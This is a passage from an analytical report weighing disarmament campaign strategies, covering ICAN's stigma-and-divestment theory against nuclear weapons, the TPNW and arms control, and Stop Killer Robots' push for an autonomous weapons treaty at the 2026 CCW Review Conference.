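The campaigners want to keep focusing on human suffering, working in partnership and supporting international law, but are willing to change nearly everything else if necessary. They suggest telling more success stories, such as the 55 million stockpiled landmines that states have destroyed. Campaigns could share communications or finance staff, apply for money together and split the cost of travel to UN meetings. Van Rooijen argued against working in isolation, which fits her decision to widen her campaign's mandate.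 The guide also presents the campaign on autonomous weapons as a way to keep the whole movement relevant.

The guide recommends appealing to national security, for example by arguing that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. That may well persuade a defence ministry, but it also encourages the ministry to judge the ban by its own assessment of the country's security, as the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty did. A change in the military situation is less likely to undermine an argument from human suffering, although that argument evidently didn't keep those five in the treaty.

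Most of the suggestions would add work for groups that have just lost money: new allies, new media, more research and more public outreach. The clearest trade-off is where to lobby. Taslidžan wants campaigners to "speak less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC", because governments driven by national interests make their decisions at home. A small team can't do both, so it would have to choose. The advice is also hard to follow in 2026, when four disarmament treaties hold review conferences that the guide also urges campaigners to use.

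## Stigma and divestment as a strategy against nuclear weapons

ICAN has little access to the people who can dismantle nuclear weapons. Its strategy is to make these weapons so disreputable that the governments that own them eventually give them up. ICAN claims that each new signature on the TPNW "strengthens the global taboo against nuclear weapons", much as campaigners say the landmine and cluster-munition treaties strengthened the taboos against those weapons.

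For the strategy to work, five things have to be true:

1. People who learn what nuclear weapons do to human beings will judge the weapons by that harm, and not only by what they are supposed to deter.
2. Governments without nuclear weapons can agree on a ban even if every government that has them stays away.
3. The ban creates stigma, including in countries that haven't joined it.
4. Banks, cities and members of parliament in those countries act on the stigma.
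5. Their actions make nuclear weapons so costly, in money or votes, that governments cut or give up their arsenals.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17%. The 70% figure is invented. A campaigner could also reasonably answer that even a 17% chance of nuclear disarmament would be very valuable.

### How the ban came about

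The older Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. It forbids other members to acquire nuclear weapons and obliges all members to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. At the 2010 NPT review, members expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any nuclear use. Norway, Mexico and Austria built on that statement by hosting three government conferences about what a nuclear explosion would do to people.

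At the Oslo conference in March 2013, 127 governments heard from doctors, scientists and relief agencies. The Norwegian chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the victims of a nuclear detonation. In February 2014, 146 governments met in Nayarit, Mexico, where the chair called for a legally binding ban. That December, 158 governments met in Vienna, including the United States and Britain, which had skipped the first two meetings. Austria then pledged to help "fill the legal gap", because treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but no comparable treaty banned nuclear ones.

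More than 120 governments eventually endorsed Austria's pledge. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2016 to start negotiations, and on 7 July 2017 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, it was the first multilateral nuclear disarmament treaty negotiated in more than two decades.

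ICAN coordinated the non-governmental organisations at the conferences, brought survivors to speak to diplomats, and lobbied governments to endorse the pledge. Austria, Mexico and a few other governments did the formal diplomacy and had their own reasons for wanting a ban. ICAN probably did more to expand this group of governments than to start it. Persuading over 120 governments in about two years would have been much harder without campaigners in their capitals.

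FLI's part was smaller and came later. More than 3,000 scientists, including about 30 Nobel laureates, signed its open letter supporting the negotiations, and FLI presented the letter at the UN in 2017. The General Assembly had already voted to negotiate by then, so the letter can't have caused the talks. It may have helped diplomats answer the charge that a ban was naive, but it is hard to identify a vote or clause that it changed.

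Campaigners still argue mainly from the harm nuclear weapons do to people. ICAN's online memorial tells the stories of more than 400 of the estimated 38,000 children killed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At the TPNW's first Review Conference in December 2026, the Finnish neurologist Kati Juva spoke for IPPNW (2026), the international physicians' movement that helps to steer ICAN. She began by talking about what medicine can do when there is no cure.

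Few defenders of deterrence would dispute any of this evidence. They think the horror is why deterrence works, because no sane leader would start a war that could end that way. So describing the harm doesn't settle the argument. It did persuade many governments, but almost all of them had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so they could accept the conclusion without giving anything up.

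### Who has moved since 2021

The treaty is growing slowly. It gained only two parties between February 2025 and the opening of the Review Conference in November 2026, bringing the total to 75, with another 26 signatories. At that rate, it would take decades for all the countries with no stake in nuclear deterrence to join, let alone those that have one.

ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) reports that the treaty's parties agreed at the Review Conference to stigmatise any state's possession of nuclear weapons and to challenge the "fallacy" of deterrence.

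NATO governments don't seem to feel much of this stigma. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's parties, in 2022 and 2023. No NATO member observed the Review Conference, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*, and neither did Japan, although Japanese survivors of the atomic bombings, the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and some opposition politicians went. If stigma were gradually influencing American allies, we would expect more of them to attend over time. Those that had attended most likely stopped because Russia's war in Ukraine made them more anxious to keep American protection.

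ICAN has much more support among cities and members of parliament than among national governments. By the end of 2025, 1,070 cities and municipalities had called on their governments to join the TPNW, and 2,189 members of parliament in 27 countries had pledged to work for it. Athens became the twelfth capital of a NATO country to join the cities' appeal. None of those twelve countries has joined the treaty. A city council can support it without giving anything up, because councils don't make defence policy.

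Some of this work has gone beyond endorsements. After ICAN and a Hiroshima survivor briefed the foreign affairs committee of the Italian parliament in 2025, the opposition Democratic Party tabled a resolution asking the government to engage constructively with the treaty. Italy hosts American nuclear weapons, so even a debate there has some value. The Swiss popular initiative collected more than 100,000 signatures, so the government and parliament must take a position and voters will eventually decide. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, but its referendum will test whether a majority cares about the ban when the vote has consequences.

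### How the 23% was counted

There is more data on banks and pension funds than on any other part of the theory. PAX and ICAN publish *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports listing the financial institutions that finance companies building nuclear weapons. In 2025 they announced that the number of institutions with significant investments had fallen by 23% since the TPNW came into force. In a text reposted as CND Salisbury's *At Great Cost* (2025), ICAN credited the treaty: "The ban on nuclear weapons is making financial institutions reconsider their ties".

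The percentage matches a fall from 338 institutions to 260. Common Dreams (2021) reported the higher number in November 2021, and the lower one comes from PAX and ICAN's *At Great Cost* (2025). But the count rose to 301 in the next edition, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026).

| Data collected up to | Institutions | Shares and bonds held | Loans and underwriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
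| July 2021 | 338 | No separate figure | No separate figure | $685 billion |
| 2023 | 287 | $477 billion | $276 billion | $753 billion |
| August 2024 | 260 | $514 billion | $270 billion | $784 billion |
| September 2025 | 301 | $709 billion | $300 billion | $1,009 billion |

The 23% figure is therefore out of date. The count is now 11% lower than in 2021, and more than half of the earlier decline was reversed in a single edition.

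To get on the list, an investor must own at least 0.5% of the shares or bonds of one of the profiled companies, and a bank must have lent to one or helped it sell shares or bonds within the last few years. The 0.5% threshold keeps the list to a practical length. According to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Who invests?*, a 0.1% threshold would have produced a list of nearly 3,000 institutions, most of them with tiny holdings.

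The 0.5% threshold has some odd effects. The 2026 list includes a public pension fund in Illinois with $2 million invested, because that was more than 0.5% of a small total. A fund with $400 million in a company worth $100 billion wouldn't appear, because it would own only 0.4%. An investor can also drop off the list by cutting a holding from 0.6% to 0.4% for reasons unrelated to ethics.

Several other things could lower the count without any stigma:

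- Loans end. Under the rules in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Methodology*, a bank that lent money in 2021 and got it back by September 2023 would have dropped off the 2025 list even if it was happy to lend again.
- Financial firms merge. The researchers list parent groups, so two investors become one when one buys the other.
- The list of companies changes. It went from 25 to 24 and back to 25, and each company has its own investors.
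- The researchers changed some of the databases they name as sources between the last two editions, which might account for part of the recent rise as well.

The turnover is also large. In the 2021 edition, 127 institutions left the list and 75 joined it, for a net fall of 52. The total changed even before the treaty existed. The Los Angeles Times' *Hundreds of banks help finance nuclear weapons, report says* (2012) described an ICAN report that named more than 300 institutions. The last edition before 2021, published after governments had adopted the TPNW, listed 390.

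Some evidence supports ICAN's side, though. The count fell in every edition from 2021 to 2025, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when politicians were urging investors to put more money into arms companies. In 2023 the researchers also started to count work on nuclear-armed submarines, which should have made the list longer. I think some institutions probably divested because nuclear weapons had become embarrassing, but the count can't show how many.

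The amounts invested are no better a test. NTI's *Risky Business*, a blog post from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, describes the fall from 287 to 260 as an "exodus of capital", but the value of the shares and bonds rose by $36.7 billion over the same period. That rise doesn't prove that stigma failed, because a fund's holdings gain value when share prices go up, even if it buys nothing. A more useful measure would be what fraction of each company the departing investors had owned, and whether they had announced a policy.

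### Banks that changed their rules

Written policies are better evidence of intentions. PAX's 2023 report on these policies profiled 109 financial institutions, according to Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction*. To qualify for the report's "Hall of Fame", an institution must exclude whole companies, not just their nuclear projects, and apply the rule to all its products. The researchers then check its holdings. ICAN lists 133 investors, with $4.7 trillion under management, that have expressed support for the TPNW, but a comment to the press is enough to qualify.

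Many recent changes have loosened investors' restrictions on nuclear-weapon producers. Muñoz and Snyder report that the Danish pension fund PFA relaxed its exclusion and can now buy shares in companies such as Airbus, BAE Systems and Boeing. The Swedish insurer Länsförsäkringar also relaxed its rules. Allianz, the German insurer and asset manager, decided to allow nuclear-weapon producers into funds that it markets as sustainable. The Swedish bank SEB now accepts such companies if they are headquartered in a NATO country.

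Norway's government pension fund matters much more to both sides. In 2024 it excluded General Dynamics, L3Harris and the Indian company Larsen & Toubro over nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended the fund's ethical guidelines pending a review, and it expects to vote on new ones in June 2027. The suspended guidelines date from 2004, well before the TPNW, so they were not a result of the treaty.

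Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'* (2026) reports a survey by the investment bank Jefferies in which 38% of fund managers prohibited stakes in makers of nuclear weapons and 34% allowed investment in nuclear weaponry. The Jefferies analysts called nuclear weapons "the most contentious boundary" in defence investing. So a stigma remains, but many managers have loosened their policies in recent years. Those who allow nuclear exposure often tie it to alliances or treaties.

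Several financial institutions cite the NPT rather than the TPNW to justify investing in companies that work on the arsenals of NATO members, since the NPT recognises the United States, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. The European Commission took a similar position in December 2025, when it replaced "controversial weapons" in its sustainable-finance rules with "prohibited weapons". It limited the new term to landmines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons, which leaves out nuclear weapons. Twelve European financial institutions had asked it for a wider definition. This is a serious setback for the campaigners, because their theory assumes that a ban will make people treat nuclear weapons as prohibited.

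Four American firms (Vanguard, BlackRock, Capital Group and State Street) hold just over half of the $709 billion. All but Capital Group mostly run funds that buy whatever is in a stock index. Only three of the 301 institutions, all South African, come from countries that have joined the TPNW. Few of the treaty's members had large arms investors before they joined, so this may not show that the ban works where it is law.

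### FLI's divestment campaign

In 2016, before the treaty existed, FLI campaigned for universities and cities to sell their investments in nuclear-weapon producers. Open Philanthropy had doubts about the plan. The campaign's main success was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council voted unanimously to oppose investing the city's $1 billion pension fund in companies that make or upgrade nuclear weapons. The mayor announced the vote that April at an MIT conference on nuclear war that FLI had helped to organise.

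FLI presented the decision as a $1 billion divestment, but $1 billion was the size of the whole fund, not of its nuclear investments. A separate retirement board manages the money, and it is unclear whether the board sold anything. No university seems to have made a comparable decision.

Even if the Cambridge fund had put every dollar into these companies and then sold it all, the sale would have amounted to about 0.14% of the shares and bonds in the latest count. The campaign made more sense as publicity. FLI could use local news of a council vote in the home city of Harvard and MIT in its campaigning elsewhere, although few other cities seem to have followed.

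### From embarrassment to fewer warheads

If many more funds sold their shares, other investors would buy them, perhaps at a slightly lower price, and the companies would still have their government contracts. Honeywell's outstanding nuclear contracts are potentially worth at least $75 billion and General Dynamics' at least $28 billion. A company whose main customer is the Pentagon depends little on the goodwill of investors such as Danish pension funds. Divestment could still raise its borrowing costs or make it harder to recruit, but the campaigns have little evidence of either.

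A company can leave the nuclear weapons business without affecting the arsenal. In September 2024, Jacobs Solutions spun off the part of its business that helps run the Nevada nuclear test site, and campaigners took Jacobs off their list. Amentum took over the work and replaced Jacobs on the list.

The pressure also falls unevenly. Of the 25 companies on the list, 22 are American or European, two are Indian and one is Chinese. None is Russian, though Russia has the largest arsenal, because Russian nuclear producers are state-owned or their finances are secret. Campaigners can't use shareholders to embarrass the Russian government, and Russian or Chinese citizens who started a movement against their country's weapons would run serious risks. Critics can therefore say that the strategy, if it worked, would disarm the democracies first and leave their rivals armed. Campaigners would answer that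 the TPNW binds everyone equally and that its parties criticise all nine nuclear-armed states. That is true of the treaty, but divestment still puts most of its pressure on American and European companies.

No nuclear-armed state has yet joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. ICAN reports that six of them enlarged their arsenals in 2025: Britain, China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. France announced in March 2026 that it would build more warheads, its first increase since 1992. The nine nuclear-armed states together spent more than $100 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024, about 11% more than the year before. These figures suggest that their governments do not yet consider the weapons too costly to keep.

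Defenders of the theory can argue that arsenals might have grown faster without the treaty, and nobody can rule that out. Melissa Parke has offered more specific evidence. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports her saying that the Review Conference had affected the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims that week.

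The timing suggests that the TPNW may have contributed to both measures, though British veterans and French Polynesians had already campaigned on these issues for decades. Both measures also deal with past tests, and a government can compensate test victims while still buying new weapons. The TPNW may well help those victims, which would count in its favour even if it never led to fewer warheads.

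### The case for arms control

The main rival strategy is to work with the nuclear-armed governments on limits, inspections and ways to avoid accidental war. Its supporters have a strong argument, because only those governments can dismantle their warheads, and they have cut the world's total from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. American and Soviet, later Russian, leaders negotiated many of the cuts and made others unilaterally when relations improved. Their treaties included inspections to check compliance. No government has dismantled a warhead because of the TPNW.

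Arms control can also make the remaining weapons less dangerous. A hotline between leaders or advance notice of missile tests may prevent a war that neither side wants, and both governments can accept such measures while still believing in deterrence. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They needed no public campaign or change of doctrine. If the chance of nuclear war this decade depends mostly on misunderstandings in a crisis, such work is more urgent than building a taboo, which might take fifty years.

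Campaigners reply that this approach has been tried for long enough. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. That left the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972, as the president of the UN General Assembly noted in UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Most of the big cuts came before ICAN existed. Governments that accept limits out of self-interest can abandon them when their interests change, and campaigners want a norm that holds even when relations between presidents are bad.

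Arms controllers can accept all of that and still ask why stigma would do better. Hostility between the major powers hurts both strategies. Russia's suspicion of the United States makes inspections difficult and makes Russian leaders indifferent to what Austria thinks.

In principle the two can coexist. The TPNW's supporters insist that it complements the NPT, a position that delegations repeated at the treaty's first review conference, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The conflict is over what campaigners may say about a nuclear-armed government that behaves well. Risk reduction depends on treating some ways of handling nuclear weapons as more responsible than others, and rewarding the better ones. The TPNW's parties rejected the idea of "responsible" behaviour with nuclear weapons in March 2025, because it makes ownership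 sound respectable. A campaign that praises Britain for its careful procedures weakens its case that Britain shouldn't have the weapons, but refusing to distinguish between careful and reckless owners gives them less reason to be careful.

### The two reviews of 2026

Both treaties held review conferences in 2026. The NPT's ended in New York on 22 May after four weeks, and its Vietnamese president, Do Hung Viet, didn't put the final text forward for adoption. It was the third NPT review conference in a row to fail, after those in 2015 and 2022.

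Negotiators had already removed most of what might cause offence. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that they had dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", expressions of concern about North Korea, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on Iran and argues that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes. If he is right, the failure, which leaves the NPT in force, reveals less about disarmament than campaigners might think. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, sees wider divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

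The TPNW's first Review Conference ran from 30 November to 4 December. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They set up a voluntary mechanism to match communities harmed by nuclear use and testing with governments and organisations that offer help. They put off creating a trust fund to pay for this work but appointed a special committee to prepare one. Forty-six countries attended as observers. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, which largely explains the consensus.

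The parties also called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, because AI in command and early-warning systems could make nuclear war more likely. Arms controllers make the same kind of risk-reduction demand, and a government could fully meet it without giving up any warheads.

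## Choosing a demand and a forum: the autonomous weapons treaty

ICAN got its treaty by going ahead without the nuclear-armed states. Stop Killer Robots has spent most of its existence seeking a treaty in the CCW, where the major military powers are members and any of them can refuse, as several did again in November 2026.

A campaign on autonomous weapons has to decide what to demand: which weapons a treaty should ban, which it should only restrict, and whether the rules should be legally binding. It also has to choose the forum in which governments will negotiate. The two choices affect each other, because a demand that 130 governments support can still be hopeless in a forum where one government can block it.

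### From a ban to two tiers

At its launch in 2013, Stop Killer Robots wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, before any army came to rely on them. By the end of November 2018, 27 governments had endorsed a ban, including the Holy See and Palestine. None of them was a leading developer of the weapons, and only about five governments had been joining them each year.

A total ban would also cover weapons that hardly anybody wants to get rid of. Many warships carry guns that detect an incoming missile and shoot it down automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. These guns fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but they mostly fire at missiles over open water.

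The campaign and its allies gradually moved to a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, a Canadian member of the campaign credits the CCW talks with helping governments to see that a treaty needs both tiers. Roughly, the campaign wants this division:

- **Prohibited:** autonomous weapons that target people, and those that people can't meaningfully control. A drone that hunts for anyone holding a rifle would be banned. So would a weapon that keeps learning after launch, if its commander can't know what it will attack.
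- **Regulated:** everything else, such as a ship's missile defences or a drone that looks for tanks. The rules could limit the kinds of target and the area and time in which the weapon operates, and require that a person can switch it off.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, draws a similar line, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Shortly before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a new CCW protocol with both tiers.

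The softer demand attracted more governments. By 2023 more than 70 wanted new international law on these weapons, but only a little over 30 explicitly called for a prohibition, hardly more than in 2018. The campaign now counts 130 governments that have supported a binding instrument of some kind.

### Why campaigners single out weapons that target people

Soldiers may not attack civilians, or enemy fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A tank is recognizable throughout a battle, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his sheep, or a soldier about to surrender. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR the risk of misidentifying targets was "incredibly high".

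Better software might reduce the risk of mistakes, and some defenders of autonomous weapons think it could eventually make fewer than a frightened young soldier would. But the moral objection doesn't depend on the error rate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, considers the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross.

Campaigners also worry that autonomous weapons will spread. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that unless governments ban the weapons, armed groups and criminal organisations would find them easier to obtain, according to dnoticias.pt's *Portugal e mais 97 países apoiam tratado que limite armas autónomas* (2026). A treaty wouldn't bind these groups, but it could reduce the number of factories making weapons they could buy.

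The boundary between the tiers is not very clear. Tanks have crews, so a weapon that targets tanks still kills people, and a drone programmed to attack pickup trucks would in effect target their drivers. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Türk wants the ban to include weapons that target people in practice, even if nobody designed them to.

In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots nevertheless asked governments to negotiate from a draft by CCW experts that lacked this ban, and proposed to deal with weapons that target people during the negotiations. That was probably the only way to get a majority behind one text. But governments that had left the ban out would then have to agree to add it. Without it, the upper tier would mostly contain weapons that can't comply with existing humanitarian law, which are already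 illegal to use.

### What the CCW can and can't do

The CCW's ban on blinding lasers shows that states can agree by consensus to ban a weapon that nobody depends on yet. Blinding lasers were a single type of device, and armies had many other ways to fight. Autonomy, however, can be built into almost any weapon, and Project Ploughshares observes that few governments will prohibit something they increasingly regard as the future of warfare.

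The need for consensus also weakens a text long before anyone votes on it. A CCW group of governmental experts spent three years drafting non-binding "elements" of a possible instrument, finishing on 5 September 2026. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. It still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

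Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose negotiations on a new protocol, and the UN secretary-general must call a conference if a majority agrees, so no single government can veto the start of negotiations. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in August as a fallback and put the majority at 65 members. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way that governments adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so Russia could argue that it would still have a veto at the end.

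### Landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade

The landmine and cluster-munition treaties both followed a failure in the CCW. In 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but didn't ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban, and 122 did. In November 2006 a CCW review conference declined to open negotiations on cluster munitions. Norway immediately announced its own talks, and 107 governments adopted a treaty in May 2008. Each process took less than two years, while the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for more than twelve.

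These treaties moved quickly because the governments most likely to object didn't take part in the negotiations. But those governments aren't bound by the treaties. The United States, for example, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Members can also leave, and five countries recently left the mine treaty.

The landmine campaigners had advantages that Stop Killer Robots lacks. Mines had been maiming civilians for decades, and the cause of the injuries was clear. After a drone strike, outsiders often can't tell how much of the decision a person made. According to IBTimes UK, experts told the news agency DPA in November 2026 that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. But Stop Killer Robots said that armies had already tested or used such weapons, including in Ukraine and Gaza.

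A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines. Inspectors can count the mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which 117 drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, illustrates the problem. According to Project Ploughshares, people chose the targets, but once a drone had locked on, it could finish the attack even if jamming cut the link to its operator. A treaty would probably treat these drones as human-controlled because a person had picked the target, but an observer on the ground could not have known that.

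The other alternative is the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its resolutions aren't binding on their own, but a majority can open treaty negotiations, as it did for the TPNW, or adopt a finished treaty for governments to join. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three. Britain, France and Germany joined, and China followed in 2020, but Russia never signed it and the United States never ratified it.

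The Arms Trade Treaty is an encouraging precedent for campaigners because a veto in one forum didn't stop it. But its negotiators had a complete text that nearly everyone could accept, including the United States at the time. The experts on autonomous weapons have only a list of elements, which several important governments don't want to become law.

### The 2015 letter, "Slaughterbots" and the 2018 pledge

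FLI took up the issue early and concentrated on scientists and the public. In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, it released an open letter that warned of an arms race and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 1,000 AI experts signed, along with supporters such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak.

The letter made it harder to dismiss the weapons as science fiction, since people who understood the technology were worried about it. CCW members set up their formal group of experts the following year, but they had been meeting informally since 2014 and might well have formed the group without the letter.

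In November 2017, FLI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released "Slaughterbots", a short film about palm-sized drones that identify people by their faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that armies could defend against such drones and that a treaty wouldn't stop terrorists from building them.

Ipsos polled adults about autonomous weapons before and after the film. In January 2017, 56% of those surveyed in 23 countries were opposed, and in December 2018, 61% were opposed in 26 countries. The rise is small and the two polls covered different sets of countries, so they can't show whether the film had any effect. The film did give people a vivid picture of a weapon that targets individuals, the kind campaigners now most want to ban.

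In July 2018 FLI published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 200 technology companies and 3,000 individuals signed. Most of them had presumably never planned to make weapons, so they gave up little by signing. Nobody enforces the pledge.

Google's employees got a more concrete result that year. About 4,000 of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to process drone surveillance footage. Google promised not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped the weapons commitment in February 2025.

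Project Ploughshares names Russell and Musk among the technologists who warned governments, and argues that political will has been missing since then. If so, the letter and the film helped to warn governments, a task campaigners had largely completed by about 2018, and more warnings from scientists would probably add little.

### Counting the governments in favour

Campaigners like to cite how many governments agree with them, but the figures for 2025 and 2026 measure very different things.

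| Date | Governments | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 164 | Voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons |
| By September 2026 | 130 | Had at some point supported a legally binding instrument |
| By September 2026 | 76 | Had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text |
| October 2026 | 163 | Voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee |
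| November 2026 | 98 | Supported a binding instrument at the Review Conference, or were open to one |

The First Committee handles disarmament and votes before the full General Assembly does. The 163 votes that Stop Killer Robots reported on 29 October 2026 were cast in the committee, while the 164 of the previous December were cast in the full Assembly, so the difference of one vote doesn't show a drop in support. A resolution in December 2024 got 166 votes, so support for these resolutions is very broad but isn't growing. Voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. The ICRC pointed out that the October text called on states to negotiate an instrument, but an instrument doesn't have to be a treaty.

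The figure of 76 governments is smaller but more informative. It comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring project. The count was 46 at the end of 2025. Another 26 governments joined in March 2026, partly through a statement by the African members of the CCW, and four more joined in September. Seventy of the 76 belong to the CCW and make up a majority of its members.

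In theory, that is enough for an Article 8 conference. But a government can think a text is good enough to negotiate from without wanting to overrule Russia. The 47 countries that supported Brazil's joint statement in September promised to work with all delegations towards a consensus.

The count of 98 states may also overstate support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to the statement that dnoticias.pt quotes, some of these states had only shown openness to the idea. The campaign listed France as a supporter, though France later proposed a document that would be only partly binding.

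These totals don't measure how much a government cares. Automated Decision Research also looked at the 26 countries that spoke most often in the experts' formal discussions in March, where Russia spoke more than anyone else. Thirteen of the 26 supported a binding instrument, eight didn't, and five hadn't declared a position.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW open negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners wanted the negotiators to finish within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines.

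Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, the first day of the conference, by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other country backed the demand, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to block the agenda alone. Members spent much of the week in informal talks to get round the obstruction. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots complained that excluding civil society from many of the discussions made it harder to raise humanitarian concerns. The disputes over procedure also left the conference no time for its ordinary job of reviewing how members were applying the convention.

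Negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Members agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems", said the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni (Notizie.it, 2026). The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. The decision doesn't mention a binding instrument. Thöni explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

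Russia got most of the blame, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, and members adopted wording close to Germany's. A Brazilian diplomat complained that some countries were "hiding behind Russia".

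If the EU diplomats are right, campaigners who took the treaty to another forum would lose at least seven members, including several of the countries most likely to build the weapons. They would lose only one important member if Russia were the only real obstacle.

Stanciuc reports that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which supported the treaty, also softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

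Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that members hadn't agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize and later founded the legal advocacy group Lex International, accused governments of putting off the decision for another two years. FLI's Max Tegmark said governments had settled for more talk while the weapons "enable atrocities".

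The campaigners lost on legal form but did better on timing, since two years is closer to the one year they wanted than to the American five. The experts' job has changed from listing elements to developing an instrument. Thöni expects them to work out which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, so the two-tier approach seems to have survived.

### Does demanding a treaty block smaller gains?

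In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, partly blames the deadlock on a "ban or bust" mentality. He argues that governments privately consider a much wider range of options than the public debate suggests. They could issue political declarations, or guidance on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Such steps might influence how armies behave and make a treaty easier later. He thinks governments may agree on more than they realise, though he concedes that franker discussion could also show they are further apart.

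Campaigners reply that they have already tried the gradual approach. CCW members agreed on non-binding principles in 2019, and armies have kept developing the weapons since. Stop Killer Robots argues that governments have talked for long enough and should settle their remaining differences by negotiating.

Voluntary rules haven't reliably kept the support of the United States either, although keeping it is one of the main arguments for them. More than 60 countries have endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, but Project Ploughshares saw no sign that the current American administration intended to support it.

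Blanchard's criticism would be more convincing if someone could name a useful rule on autonomous weapons that campaigners had blocked. Campaigners have no vote in the CCW, and their government allies accepted the weaker deal in November. The two-tier demand is a large concession, since it would let armies keep many autonomous weapons.

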